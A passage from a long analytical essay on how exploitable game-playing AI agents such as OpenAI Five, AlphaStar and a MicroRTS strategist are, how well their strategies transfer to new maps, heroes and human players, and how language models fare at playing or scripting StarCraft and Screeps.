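By this measure, OpenAI Five was almost as exploitable as an agent can be. The second agent that Berner and colleagues trained from scratch beat it in more than 98% of games, which puts OpenAI Five's exploitability above 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. But the second agent had learned through ordinary self-play, not by training to exploit OpenAI Five's weaknesses, and was probably a better player. People who ask whether an agent is exploitable usually want to know whether a worse player can beat it with a trick, and whether other players could copy the trick. The formula doesn't distinguish losing to a trick like that from losing to a better player.

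### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played a one-on-one version of the game, in which each player controls a single hero and wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the bot's week at The International that August. The bot beat most of the professionals it played, and won all ten games against one of the game's top players.

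A professional called Pajkatt won one game against the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains charges when an enemy casts spells nearby, which its owner can turn into health. Pajkatt tempted the bot into a fight that it seemed to be winning, then healed himself and won. The bot was normally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. OpenAI had given it a few dozen sets of items to choose from, and it trained against copies of itself that chose from the same sets.

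OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to the list and continued training. Three days later, another professional, Sumail, noticed that the bot was casting its damaging spells from out of its enemy's sight. This stops the enemy's wand from charging, which OpenAI's team hadn't known. OpenAI doesn't say when the bot began doing this, but it may have learned to because its training opponents had started buying wands early. If so, adding one item to training both fixed a weakness and produced a surprising tactic.

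Another change that week showed how closely the bot's play depended on its training partners. A new version kept losing a lot of health at the start of the game, and the team considered going back to an older one before realizing that the bot was baiting other bots into attacking too eagerly. The habit disappeared with further self-play, as the bot learned to counter the bait. Someone watching only the opening would probably have thought the bot was making a mistake, and the tactic might have failed against a patient human opponent.

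OpenAI also set the bot up at an event where players tried to beat it by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games, and the successful methods fell into three groups:

- **Creep pulling.** The player attracts the enemy's creeps just as they appear, and does this again and again until dozens of them are chasing the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually falls.
- **Early speed.** The player buys two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, and becomes much faster than the bot. This gives a quick first kill, and the player then has to use the lead to get a second.
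- **Early spells.** The player kills the bot at level one by landing three to five damaging spells in quick succession.

The third method is hardly a trick, since OpenAI says it takes a lot of skill, and the players who managed it were rated between 6,000 and 7,000, far above average. The early speed items worked for much the same reason as Pajkatt's wand. Creep pulling is the clearest exploit because it hardly involves fighting the bot. The bot's copies had presumably never led a line of creeps around the map, so training would not have taught the bot how to respond.

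Unfamiliar behaviour didn't always work. One player tried to distract the bot by rushing at it with his courier, and failed.

OpenAI expected it could fix the three problems the way it had fixed the wand problem, by adding the missing situations to training. It didn't think this would be enough for the five-player game, where an agent would have to handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen".

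### Two defeats at The International 2018

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International in August 2018. *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI's report on the matches, says that the agent kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. On 22 August it played paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world. paiN started well, the agent recovered some ground in the middle of the game, and paiN won with a series of strategic attacks after about 51 minutes. The next day the agent lost to a team of Chinese stars after 45 minutes.

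The Wire described several weaknesses in the agent's play. Its heroes stayed together when they should have split up to guard the map, which left openings for the human players. They stayed in the field as though items would keep reaching them, and sometimes used a powerful spell on an enemy too weak to need it. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* reports that both human teams also amused themselves by trapping the agent's heroes in situations it couldn't get them out of.

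The trapped heroes are the best evidence here of a gap in training, because a professional would have known what to do. The defeats have several plausible causes. The opponents were much better than those the agent had beaten 17 days earlier, a third party had picked the heroes for both sides, and the agent had trained with a single courier for only six days. OpenAI didn't blame the courier change. It thought the agent needed more training and fewer bugs, and wanted to replace the remaining handwritten rules.

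A sound policy can also lose because it has a bad set of heroes. OpenAI (2018) reported that in a match earlier that August, the agent won the first two games, then lost one in which the audience had deliberately chosen poor heroes for it. A strong human team might have lost with those heroes too.

### MaNa, and then OG

MaNa's win over AlphaStar in January 2019 is harder to interpret. He had already lost five games to other AlphaStar agents, so he knew more about their style than he had in December. But he was also playing a new prototype that had to move a camera. One game can't show whether he had found a weakness that the earlier agents shared. TLO complained that the agents pulled back too many units to deal with small raids. A prepared player could exploit such a habit, and it would have been worth testing over a longer series.

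OG prepared for OpenAI Five's weaknesses more deliberately that April. According to WIN.gg, the team thought the agent handled early ambushes and random behaviour badly. One player chose Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, in a position where he is rarely played. Another used the hero Viper to kill enemy creeps before they could join the fighting. This kept the first game close until the agent began looking for large fights, most of which it won.

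OpenAI attributed the improvement since 2018 to eight times as much training, and reported that the newer version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost at The International. That shows a large gain in strength, but it's weak evidence about how the newer version would handle unfamiliar tricks. The two versions came from the same training run, so a situation new to both would rarely come up in their games.

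In a forum discussion of the match, the writer gwern asked whether the agent had learned to play from behind or had just improved its early game so much that OG never got far enough ahead to find out. Berner and colleagues say that the agent did learn to avoid fights and gather resources when behind, which partly answers the question, but not for games against a team as good as OG. Another commenter pointed out that a natural answer to five heroes attacking together is split pushing, in which fast heroes slip past them and destroy undefended buildings elsewhere, and argued that the heroes best suited to this were missing from the 17 that the agent could play with and against. If that's right, OG had to look for weaknesses without some of the heroes that players would normally use against this strategy.

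### The public games

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. Berner and colleagues wanted to see whether creative players could beat it consistently, and Irpan fully expected somebody to find a trick that it couldn't handle. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning. This favoured the human players, because a trick that worked on Friday should still have worked on Sunday. Players collected possible weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, according to ONE Esports.

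Berner and colleagues counted 3,193 teams, of which 29 won at least one game. Their 99.4% win rate for the agent includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after hero selection. Without those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The true win rate probably lies between the two, since people mostly abandoned games they expected to lose.

The defeats were very unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits ten of the 42 human wins to a single team. The other 28 winning teams therefore shared 32 wins, and at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget adds that three more teams each won three games in a row. That can't be right if the totals are, because it would take at least 44 wins.)

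If every team had the average 0.6% chance of winning each game, a team that played 50 games would have less than one chance in a trillion of winning ten, so luck doesn't explain this team's ten wins. The team was far better than the others, had found something that worked repeatedly, or both. The published totals don't settle how large a weakness it had found, but its total number of games would help to show this. Ten wins in 12 games would suggest an exploitability of around 0.67 or more, while ten wins in 100 would be impressive but wouldn't give a useful lower bound.

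The winners were strong players in general. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives their average rating as 6,500, and OpenAI put 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Even so, teams with at least one win won only 24% of their games. That figure overstates their chance of winning, because it includes teams that won their only game but leaves out equally good teams that lost theirs.

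There is little sign that players found an easy way to beat the agent. If they had, it should have spread over the weekend, and new teams should have started winning more often. The first human win came after 459 games, and WIN.gg reports that three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000. Over the whole event, 29 teams won in 7,257 games, or about four per 1,000, so new winning teams weren't appearing much faster later on. Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that handwritten bots suffer from.

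This does not prove that no such exploit existed. The average team played just over two games, barely enough to notice a weakness, and the event lasted only 78 hours. Five people also had to coordinate a trick that one person could have carried out alone against the 2017 bot. Still, players found three ways to beat that bot in about 1,000 games, and they found no widely used method against OpenAI Five in seven times as many. OpenAI Five was clearly harder to trick, at least with its 17 heroes.

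ONE Esports quotes Brockman as calling the agent's handwritten components "a clear weakness that won't change with training". He thought the agent could still learn to handle other weak areas, such as invisible enemies.

### A stock of responses?

Some people who followed AlphaStar's online games in 2019 blamed its weaknesses on the kind of policy it had learned, which they thought held a large stock of responses but couldn't reason about situations that were new to it.

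A player who is about to attack early might realise that the opponent could answer with flying units, and build some defences first without having to lose a game to learn this. Training can produce the same behaviour without this reasoning. Agents that attack at once lose to agents with flying units, so training gradually replaces them with agents that build defences first. The final policy plays as though it had anticipated flying units, but only because some training opponent used them. If none had, the policy could only respond to flying units as it would to whatever looks most similar.

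One game seemed to illustrate the problem. AlphaStar, playing as Terran, had trapped its new soldiers among its own buildings. A human player would have lifted a building out of the way. AlphaStar destroyed one instead, then started to rebuild it before the soldiers had left.

The 2017 bot's failures fit the argument's prediction well. The bot generalised to new combinations of familiar things, but not to a new kind of thing. It could judge fights across many combinations of health and position, most of which it had never seen exactly, but it misjudged them when its opponent had one unfamiliar source of healing.

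The public games suggest that OpenAI Five had more than a list of memorised answers, since thousands of teams tried to confuse it and won only 42 games. Brockman made a similar point on Twitter, quoted by Packt Hub (2019). He wrote that after the defeats of 2018, people said the agent couldn't do strategy, so OpenAI trained it for longer. He said that it now lost 0.7% of its games against players online, and people said it couldn't adapt. He asked what they would say if OpenAI trained it for longer again.

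The rarity of the defeats rules out a small or rigid stock of responses. It is weaker evidence against a very large stock, because most teams probably played fairly normal Dota 2. Brockman's answer also addresses only part of the criticism. More training may well remove a weakness, but a frozen agent will keep losing to the same trick until somebody retrains it, whereas a human team can change its play in the next game.

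Both agents also adjusted during games. OpenAI Five went off to gather resources when it fell behind, and AlphaStar withdrew from fights that were going badly. Vinyals and TLO later showed games in which AlphaStar scouted for particular enemy buildings, though they agreed that it was worse at scouting than at other things. These examples show that the agents didn't follow a fixed script, but they don't show reasoning about anything new. In self-play, one side is behind in almost every game, so OpenAI Five had practised playing from behind for thousands of years of game time.

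The critics are probably right that a learned policy can't work out an answer to a new kind of attack, but too dismissive of the huge range of positions it can respond to sensibly. Whether it needs to work out new answers depends on how much of what its opponents might do has already appeared in training.

### Widening the training, or choosing a strategy during the game

Most remedies try to bring more of those possibilities into training. Adding the early wand to the 2017 bot's list did this for one tactic, and OpenAI Five's developers later varied heroes and items at random. Exploiters add new possibilities automatically, and Huang and colleagues gave their exploiters explicit goals to help them find more weaknesses. All of these methods depend on finding a problem before an opponent does.

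*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to let an agent choose its strategy during play. The agent plays MicroRTS, a small research game in which workers gather resources and build barracks, which produce three kinds of soldier. Light soldiers generally beat ranged soldiers, ranged beat heavy, and heavy beat light.

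Their system has two parts. The executor is a neural network that controls every unit, while the strategist gives it orders. Each set of orders covers the economy, the kind of army, its position on the map and the use of the workers, and there are 192 possible combinations. In training, the executor tries to win the game while also carrying out each order at least 80% of the time. If its success rate $\rho_c$ for order $c$ falls below the target $\tau_c$, the system increases the weight $\lambda_c$ on obeying that order:

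$$\lambda_c \leftarrow \lambda_c + \eta\,(\tau_c - \rho_c).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step. When the executor exceeds the target, the weight falls and training can concentrate on winning again.

The strategist doesn't know who the opponent is. It looks at what it has scouted, such as enemy buildings and soldiers, and estimates how likely each opponent from training would be to look like that. It then chooses the orders with the best expected result,

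$$q(g) = \sum_r b(r)\,p(r,g),$$

where $b(r)$ is its belief that it is facing opponent $r$, and $p(r,g)$ is its estimate of how often orders $g$ beat that opponent in the current stage of the game.

Suppose that light soldiers win 80% of games against opponent A and 30% against B, while ranged soldiers win 60% and 70%. If the strategist estimates a 70% chance that it faces A, light soldiers have an expected win rate of 65% and ranged soldiers 63%, so it orders light soldiers. If further scouting makes A and B equally likely, the rates become 55% and 65%, so it has a reason to switch. It treats an entirely new opponent as a mixture of ones it knows, so it still relies on a stock of responses, but it consults them explicitly and can combine them.

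Leenders and colleagues compared the system with an ordinary agent that had the same basic network, the same amount of training and the same practice opponents. They tested both against twelve programs, six of which neither agent had faced before. The table shows the results against the four strongest programs. The last column shows how the executor did when it followed one fixed set of orders for each opponent, which the researchers had chosen beforehand.

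| Opponent | Met in training? | Ordinary agent | With strategist | With fixed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | No | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| TMA | Yes | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| agent_sota | Yes | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| obiBotKenobi | No | 55% | 97% | 100% |

The ordinary agent won at least 96% of its games against four weaker programs it had never met. But it won only 55% against obiBotKenobi, which was also new to it, while it won every game against TMA, the second strongest program and two places above obiBotKenobi, after training against it. We would expect this from an agent that had adapted to its training opponents, although TMA and obiBotKenobi also play differently.

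The new system did much better against both strong unfamiliar opponents, but not because it adapted to them. The executor did about as well with fixed orders as with the strategist, and Leenders and colleagues found no significant difference against any opponent. The strategist ordered light soldiers in nearly every game. The only opponent against which it consistently changed its army was a program called coacAI, where it switched to ranged soldiers in all 100 games. The ordinary agent varied its army more between opponents but lost 97 of 100 games to the new system.

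Leenders and colleagues attribute the gain to the executor's training with orders. The orders may have made it practise with armies and economies that an ordinary agent would have dropped early, much as human strategies did for AlphaStar. It would then have met a wider range of situations, even though the list of opponents was the same. They didn't test this explanation separately.

Some orders also did nothing. The executor met its target for "offense" about 79% of the time in training, but when the researchers gave that order mid-game, the army moved no further forward than it did under "defense". An order to harass the enemy with workers had no measurable effect either. The executor had often met the targets by doing things it would have done anyway. Orders about the economy and the type of soldier did change its behaviour. Against coacAI, it won all eight games with light soldiers and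 lost all eight when they were replaced with heavy ones.

These results come from one map and one training run of each agent, so another run might give a different gap. The strategist also had little to gain from adapting on this map, because light soldiers were the best choice, or within two percentage points of it, against every opponent except coacAI. A game in which the best army changed more often would be a fairer test of adaptation. RAISocketAI, the strongest unfamiliar opponent, still won about two thirds of its games against the new system.

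## Do the strategies survive a change of map, rules or player?

Leenders and colleagues tested their agent on a single map, as DeepMind had done with the first AlphaStar, so either agent's success may have depended partly on the map. The direct way to check is to stop training the agent and test it on a new map. Researchers also call it "transfer" when an agent continues training in the new conditions, but that mostly tests how quickly it learns. If an agent still uses a tactic after retraining, the tactic may be left over from the earlier training, or the agent may have relearned it because it works in the new conditions too.

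### New maps

The first AlphaStar played on the map Catalyst, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*. A different map could change the value of a tactic considerably. Suppose an army needs 30 seconds longer to reach the enemy on another map. At the mining rates given earlier, a defender with 16 workers mines another 336 minerals in that time, enough for three Zealots. An early attack that barely succeeds on the first map would probably fail on the second.

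The later AlphaStar played all three races on four maps, so its strength didn't depend on one layout or match-up. But its rating combines the games on all four maps, so the rating doesn't measure how well the agent would play on a map it had never seen. Testing that requires a map that the researchers kept out of training.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018) ran such a test with a much weaker agent in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent trained on one map, playing as Zerg against copies of itself and a few scripted agents. On the ladder maps, it won 94% of its games against the built-in "Harder" computer player, which it had not faced in training. They report similar results on maps withheld from training.

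The agent's design made it easier to play on new maps. One of its two trained networks chose what to build and received no information about the map, so it couldn't learn anything tied to a particular place. The other chose where to send the army. It applied the same small filters to every part of the map, which helps it treat a group of enemies the same way wherever they are. Handwritten rules controlled the workers, the fighting and the first two minutes of building. The result is good evidence that simple decisions about armies can carry over to new maps, but the agent didn't learn the precise positional play that a new map would disrupt most.

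Lee and colleagues also turned on fog of war for an agent that had trained without it. With a scouting module added to fill in what it could no longer see, the agent still won 87% of its games.

*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) tests whether an agent trained on 12×12 maps in Lux, a game about gathering resources and fuelling cities, can play on 32×32 maps, which have about seven times the area. Without further training, the agent kept some of its strategies, such as having workers build cities and supply them with fuel. After further training on the large maps, it reached a higher win rate in fewer hours than an agent trained on them from scratch. Only the agent's behaviour before the extra training is evidence that the strategies themselves transferred, and the paper illustrates it with a single game.

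A MicroRTS agent can be strong after training in very narrow conditions. The best agent in *Gym-μRTS* (2021) outperformed every program in its test pool, but it had trained on one map and always started in the top left corner. In competitions, players on that map can start in either of two places. RAISocketAI, which won the 2023 competition, was fine-tuned on particular maps, but competitors can't fine-tune for the hidden maps the organisers also use. The 2024 winner, TMA, ranked first on the open maps and on the open and hidden maps combined, but these rankings don't show how it did on the hidden maps alone.

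*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (February 2026) tested a model that predicts what a player will see next, using an unfamiliar map and opponent without retraining. The test measured the accuracy of the model's predictions rather than wins. The model remained better than the alternatives on most measures of the player's own economy and army, but not on one of the measures of the enemy. This is roughly what we would expect, because a player's own economy follows the same rules on every map.

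### Surgery on a network

OpenAI Five trained for ten months while Valve updated Dota 2 and OpenAI kept adding features to the agent. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each major change would have stretched the project to about 40 months. Instead, they used a method they call surgery more than twenty times to carry the trained policy over into a changed network.

The new network should at first behave exactly like the old one:

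$$\hat\pi_{\hat\theta}(o) = \pi_\theta(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the old policy with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\hat\pi_{\hat\theta}$ is the new one. Suppose part of the network computes $2x$ from an observation $x$, and the researchers want to add a second observation $z$. They can replace $2x$ with $2x + 0z$. The output stays the same, and training can then change the zero if $z$ is useful. A random number in place of the zero would disturb decisions that already worked.

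Surgery preserves what the agent does, which isn't enough when the game has changed. If a patch halves a spell's damage, an agent that casts it as before will lose fights it used to win. OpenAI Five adapted to such patches because it kept training afterwards. But OpenAI removed one hero, Lich, from the final version because a patch had changed his abilities significantly.

This complicates comparisons between versions of the agent. OpenAI reports that the final version won 99.9% of games against the version from The International, but those games used the newer patch, on which the older version had never trained. OpenAI acknowledges that this favours the newer version. Some of the gap is therefore due to an old policy playing under unfamiliar rules, and we can't tell how much from the published figure.

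Surgery may also preserve habits that no longer make sense. In its report on the 2018 defeats, OpenAI says that the extra couriers led the agent to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle". The agent trained for almost eight months with a single courier and still attacked early and constantly against OG. The style may have been good under the new rule too, or the agent may have failed to unlearn it.

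The second agent beat OpenAI Five almost every time after training with only about a fifth as much computing power, which is some evidence that something was holding the first agent back. Berner and colleagues conclude that the first agent, with its long training history, had levelled off at a weaker standard than a fresh one could reach. They don't identify the cause, which could have been the state of the network more than any visible tactic. Still, a habit that lasts through ten months of training and several sets of rules isn't necessarily a good one under the final rules.

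### Seventeen heroes

OpenAI Five's rules left out 100 of the game's 117 heroes, as well as items that create illusions, which are copies of a hero. The number of possible matches shrinks far more than the number of heroes. With 17 heroes, there are

$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} \approx 4.9 \text{ million}$$

ways to fill two teams of five. With 117 there are about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$. If a game lasts 45 minutes, 45,000 years of practice is roughly 530 million games, or more than 100 for each pair of teams in the small pool. In the full game, the same practice would cover at most one pair in about 40 million. OpenAI Five could therefore have become good at nearly every line-up it would meet through direct experience, which no agent or person could do in ordinary Dota 2.

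Berner and colleagues trained agents with larger hero pools to test how much the extra heroes would slow training. With 80 heroes, early training was only about 20% slower than with 17. The slowdown could be worse later, because much of what an agent learns early on, such as staying alive and killing creeps, is useful with any hero.

OpenAI had less success adding heroes to its main agent. Going from 5 to 18 heroes had hardly slowed training, so after The International the team spent several weeks training with up to 25. The agent's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but not fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI hadn't established why, but suggested, among other explanations, that new heroes may need time to catch up when the agent has already mastered the others. That would explain the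 difference from the experiment, where the agent started as a beginner with every hero. Because both results involve retraining, neither shows how a frozen agent would play a hero it had never used.

The missing heroes may also have included some who could counter the agent's early attacks. A reader of Dotabuff's analysis of the OG match suggested Keeper of the Light, who clears waves of creeps well and could probably have held the towers until the human carries were too rich to beat. This is only an opinion, but OpenAI could have tested it by letting both sides pick the hero and retraining the agent.

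The agent coped with one large change without retraining. It had learned with copies of itself controlling all five heroes, but it could also play in a team with people. OpenAI had expected this to need special training and was surprised at how well it worked. The commentator Sheever said that Viper, a hero controlled by the agent, had given his life for hers. OpenAI gave no win rates for mixed teams, so we don't know how much strength the agent lost.

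### Changing one hero at a time

A cleaner test of transfer between heroes comes from Honor of Kings, a game of the same type as Dota 2. In *Honor of Kings Arena*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) released a one-on-one research version with 20 heroes, giving 400 pairings of the agent's hero with the opponent's. They trained an agent on only one pairing, with Diaochan on both sides and a scripted opponent at about a beginner's level, and it won 90% of its games.

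They then changed one hero at a time and played 98 games for each combination without retraining the agent. The win rate dropped sharply when either the opponent or the agent used a different hero. Changing the agent's hero is harsher because the same button now does something else. An agent that has learned to press the second button when an enemy comes close might now cast a completely different spell.

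Some of the drop may have had nothing to do with learning. Diaochan might be a poor match for certain heroes, and the game's designers wrote separate rules for each hero that the scripted opponent controls. The Diaochan agent never won against two of the heroes, but that result alone doesn't show whether it was playing badly or facing opponents it couldn't beat.

Two remedies that Wei and colleagues tried suggest that a lack of experience was at least part of the problem. They trained one agent on five combinations instead of one. They also trained five specialists and taught a single network to imitate them (distillation). Both improved results across the 20 combinations in each test. Five of those 20 were now used in training, so gains on them aren't transfer, but the other 15 were still new.

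### Did human players adopt the agents' strategies?

People can also adopt an agent's strategy. Human players act more slowly and face different opponents, so if the strategy worked for them, that would be good evidence that it doesn't depend on the agent's interface or the league it trained in. Professionals have a strong incentive to copy anything that wins, and StarCraft and Dota 2 replays record what they do.

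Building extra workers should have been AlphaStar's easiest habit to copy, since it takes only a few more commands. In the forum thread *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24*, one player agreed that this part of the game depends little on speed, but warned against copying one habit without the rest of the strategy. The same player proposed a good test. If agents with very different speed limits all built extra workers, that would suggest the habit was a good idea for people too.

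Professionals don't seem to have adopted AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers. At the end of 2020, a spectator of the GSL, a leading professional StarCraft II league, wrote that it had included 1,003 games since AlphaStar's demonstration. As far as this spectator knew, players had built too many workers only for other reasons, such as preparing to move them to a new base or being trapped at home. This is one person's recollection, not a count of workers, and the spectator could easily have missed a few cases. But if the habit gave people a clear advantage, it should have become common enough in two years for a regular viewer to notice. Most likely, the benefit is small for people or depends on facing opponents who raid as often as AlphaStar's did.

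There is better evidence that players adopted early buybacks, but it rests on Dotabuff's 2021 remark that professionals had begun using buybacks to attack. Comparing the number of buybacks at The International in 2018 and 2019 wouldn't confirm this, because Valve changed the respawn penalty in between. According to GosuGamers' *The International 2019 TI9 throwback meta analysis*, a buyback used to add 25% of the remaining waiting time to the penalty, and later added a flat 25 seconds.

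That change affected early buybacks most. Skipping a 32-second wait used to add 8 seconds to the hero's wait after its next death, but under the new rule it added 25. Skipping a 100-second wait added 25 seconds under either rule. If professionals made more early buybacks in 2019 despite the higher penalty, OpenAI Five would be a plausible reason. A decline would show little, since players might have liked the idea but found the new penalty too high.

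Even a clear rise would only show that players had adopted the tactic. To find out whether it worked, an analyst would have to compare teams in similar positions, because teams losing badly may buy back out of desperation and teams far ahead can afford to waste the gold.

The only evidence on giving supports more gold is discussion. In 2019 Dotabuff called the agent's ideas "absolutely worth trying", even though people lack its precision. One reader concluded that supports should take gold as well as carries, while another defended the usual division, in which carries get most of it. Neither reader cited games in which human teams had tried sharing gold more evenly. It would be useful to compare supports' share of their team's gold ten minutes into games played before and after April 2019, separately for each patch.

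### The seven-roach rush

Players were much quicker to adopt a StarCraft II opening that a program found in 2010, months after the game's release. A forum user called Lomilar had written the program, EvolutionChamber, to search for fast Zerg build orders. *Using genetic algorithms to find Starcraft 2 build orders* (Brandy, 2010) explains how it works. The user enters a goal, such as seven Roaches, which are sturdy ranged soldiers. The program simulates many lists of actions, keeps those that come closest to the goal in the least time, and changes them slightly to make new lists. It repeats this until it stops finding improvements.

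One of its first results produced seven Roaches after 4 minutes and 45 seconds of game time, according to PC Gamer's *Computer program finds devastating Starcraft 2 build orders*. Players already knew a similar attack, but it had only five Roaches and arrived almost 45 seconds later. Brandy couldn't rule out that someone had used the new build before, but he was sure it hadn't been popular.

The build broke conventions that players had good reasons to follow. Its oddest step was to make two Overlords in a row. Overlords raise the supply limit, and players normally buy each one just before they need it so that they can spend the money on workers or soldiers first. But the Zerg make all their units from larvae, and a base stops producing larvae while it has three waiting. In this build, the player already has three larvae and spare minerals while waiting for the building that unlocks Roaches.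 Using one larva for an Overlord lets the base start growing another, so the player gives up almost nothing by making the Overlord early and ends up with more larvae for Roaches.

PC Gamer's *StarCraft 2 fan creates Protoss build order program* reports that the rush had forum players "scrambling to invent a counter". It was especially effective against Protoss players, and Brandy linked to a video of someone using a version of it against a real opponent. So people did use the rush, and it won games. Brandy predicted that almost anyone who practised it could reach the highest league of the time, but none of these accounts gives a win rate.

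The build probably spread so easily because it needed no unusual speed. It consists of a few dozen orders over nearly five minutes, and a player can learn them from a short list. Anyone could also check the program's main result, the build's timing, by playing the opening alone. The value of AlphaStar's extra workers is harder to check because it depends on what the opponent does, so playing alone can't show it.

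EvolutionChamber also had a much easier problem. It had no opponent, so it couldn't adapt to a particular opponent's mistakes, but it couldn't test whether seven Roaches were worth having either. Lomilar's program found the fastest way to build the army, and people had to play the build to find out whether it won. Part of the build's early success may have come from surprise, which would have faded as players learned to prepare for it.

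The timing depended on the rules of 2010. The published list starts with an instruction for a player with ten workers, so nobody could follow it as written once players started with twelve. Blizzard's 2026 cut to eight made that first step possible again, but someone would have to rerun the search under the current rules to know whether the rest of the list is still the fastest.

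## What do language models do when they play these games or write programs that play them?

EvolutionChamber started with only the rules its author had entered. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and that text usually includes enough about StarCraft for the model to describe a cannon rush before it has played a game.

Researchers test language models on strategy games in two ways. The model can play directly, receiving a description of the position and replying with orders, or it can write a program before the game starts that then plays without it. Either way, the model's weights usually stay fixed during the test, so its strategy comes from its general training or from any information it is given about earlier games. AlphaStar learned its strategies from wins and losses in StarCraft itself, so we shouldn't expect the two kinds of system to surprise us in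 the same ways.

### Giving orders during the game

One text version of StarCraft II describes the position in words and accepts broad orders, which ordinary code then carries out. Most of the ten models tested on it beat the game's built-in computer player at level five. Models with extra training on the game also played people in real time and did about as well as gold-league players, roughly the level at which DeepMind placed the scripted Elite opponent.

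Newer models given less help have looked much weaker. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reports 171 matches of StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original game. That is the number of matches needed for 19 entrants to play each other once. The models played through coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex, which let a model run commands on a computer. Several entrants were the same model with different settings for how much it reasons before acting.

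| Model and reasoning setting | Wins | Losses | Actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, extra high | 18 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Astra, medium | 16 | 2 | 17.2 |
| Astra, low | 14 | 4 | 25.7 |
| Claude Fable | 15 | 3 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11 | 7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 6 | 18.1 |

Swerdlow judged that no model, including the unbeaten entrant, had got past beginner level, and that a beginner using a cannon rush would have won every match.

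The OpenAI models' best idea was to send a Probe, the Protoss worker, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. One Probe does little damage, but the opposing model often spent dozens of seconds reasoning about it and did nothing else in the meantime. This looks like an extreme case of a strategy that works only against certain opponents. A human player would ignore the Probe or send a worker or two after it, and would keep building while the attacker was short one worker.

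The same models were poor at everything that had to be sustained for several minutes. They delayed getting better technology, sent basic soldiers one or two at a time into defended bases, and sent workers to fight in hopeless final battles. Swerdlow traced some of this to how the models divided the work. They often started separate copies of themselves to run the economy, soldier production and the army, and these copies hardly communicated. The copy running the army sent each new soldier straight into an attack because it had no information about the other copies' plans for a larger force. The models timed their attacks much better when Swerdlow helped direct them.

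Anthropic's Claude Fable played more conventionally. It tried to build an economy and advance through the technology tree, and won one game with Mutalisks, flying Zerg units that require a long chain of buildings. In another game, a simpler army overran it after it had reached the more advanced buildings.

Grok 4.6 did very little. In one 43-minute match, it gave six batches of commands and never made a soldier. Five minutes into its games, it had an average of 7.4 workers and 537 unspent minerals, enough to buy ten more workers.

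### Is it just slowness?

Swerdlow thinks older models treated the game as turn-based and lost while they were thinking, and that this may explain why less reasoning sometimes gave better results. The table supports this explanation only weakly. Sol did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at the others, but the gap is two wins in 18 games, which luck could easily produce. Astra did better the more it reasoned, although it acted half as often.

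The number of actions can't be the main problem. DeepMind trained one AlphaStar agent that could make only about 26 actions a minute, and it was still far stronger than Elite. The language models weren't much slower than that on average, though Brood War and StarCraft II are different games and the two action counts may not be comparable. But the AlphaStar agent had learned which actions were worth making and could spread them over the game. A language model that makes 25 actions in a burst and then reasons for a minute has nearly the same average, but it misses any attack that starts while it is reasoning.

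AlphaStar's critics suspected that its speed made it look cleverer than it was. Language models, by contrast, may have learned more about the game than their play shows. They can explain why a player should gather an army before attacking, but that doesn't help if nothing is tracking the army when it is time to attack.

In one of Swerdlow's games, GPT-5.6 Terra, playing as Terran, lost its army and its main base, then lifted off its last Command Center, the Terran main building, and flew it towards the opposite corner of the map. It survived for another six minutes. The early StarCraft II agents of 2017 had learned a similar tactic, flying their buildings away because a tie scored better than a loss. GPT-5.6 Terra received no such training in these matches, and probably drew on written descriptions of what human Terran players do when they are losing.

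### Writing the program beforehand

A model that writes a program doesn't have to keep up with the game, because the program does the playing. This lets it use tactics that need rapid commands, such as kiting. At the pace of the earlier example, kiting with one Stalker takes 60 commands a minute. None of the models in the table came near that rate, even when commanding a whole army. A few lines of code can kite with every soldier at once until the game ends.

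LLM Skirmish, published in February 2026, is a benchmark built on a version of Screeps, a strategy game that people play by writing JavaScript. Each side starts with one soldier, three workers and a building that can make units, and wins by destroying the enemy's building. If both buildings are still standing after 2,000 steps, the side with the higher score wins.

The developers ran five tournaments of five rounds each, with the same five models in every tournament. In each round, every model wrote a script, and each script played all the others once. From the second round on, a model could see the results of its matches in the previous round and revise its script. The developers call this in-context learning, meaning that a model improves by using text in its input while its network stays the same. In total, each model submitted 25 scripts and played 100 matches.

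| Model | Wins in 100 matches | Change in win rate, round 1 to round 5 | Favourite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | +20% | Ranged soldiers that back away while shooting |
| GPT 5.2 | 68 | +7% | Soldiers fast enough to dominate swampy ground |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 | +6% | Fast, fragile soldiers with strong attacks |
| GLM 4.7 | 32 | +16% | Concentrated fire on the most dangerous enemy |
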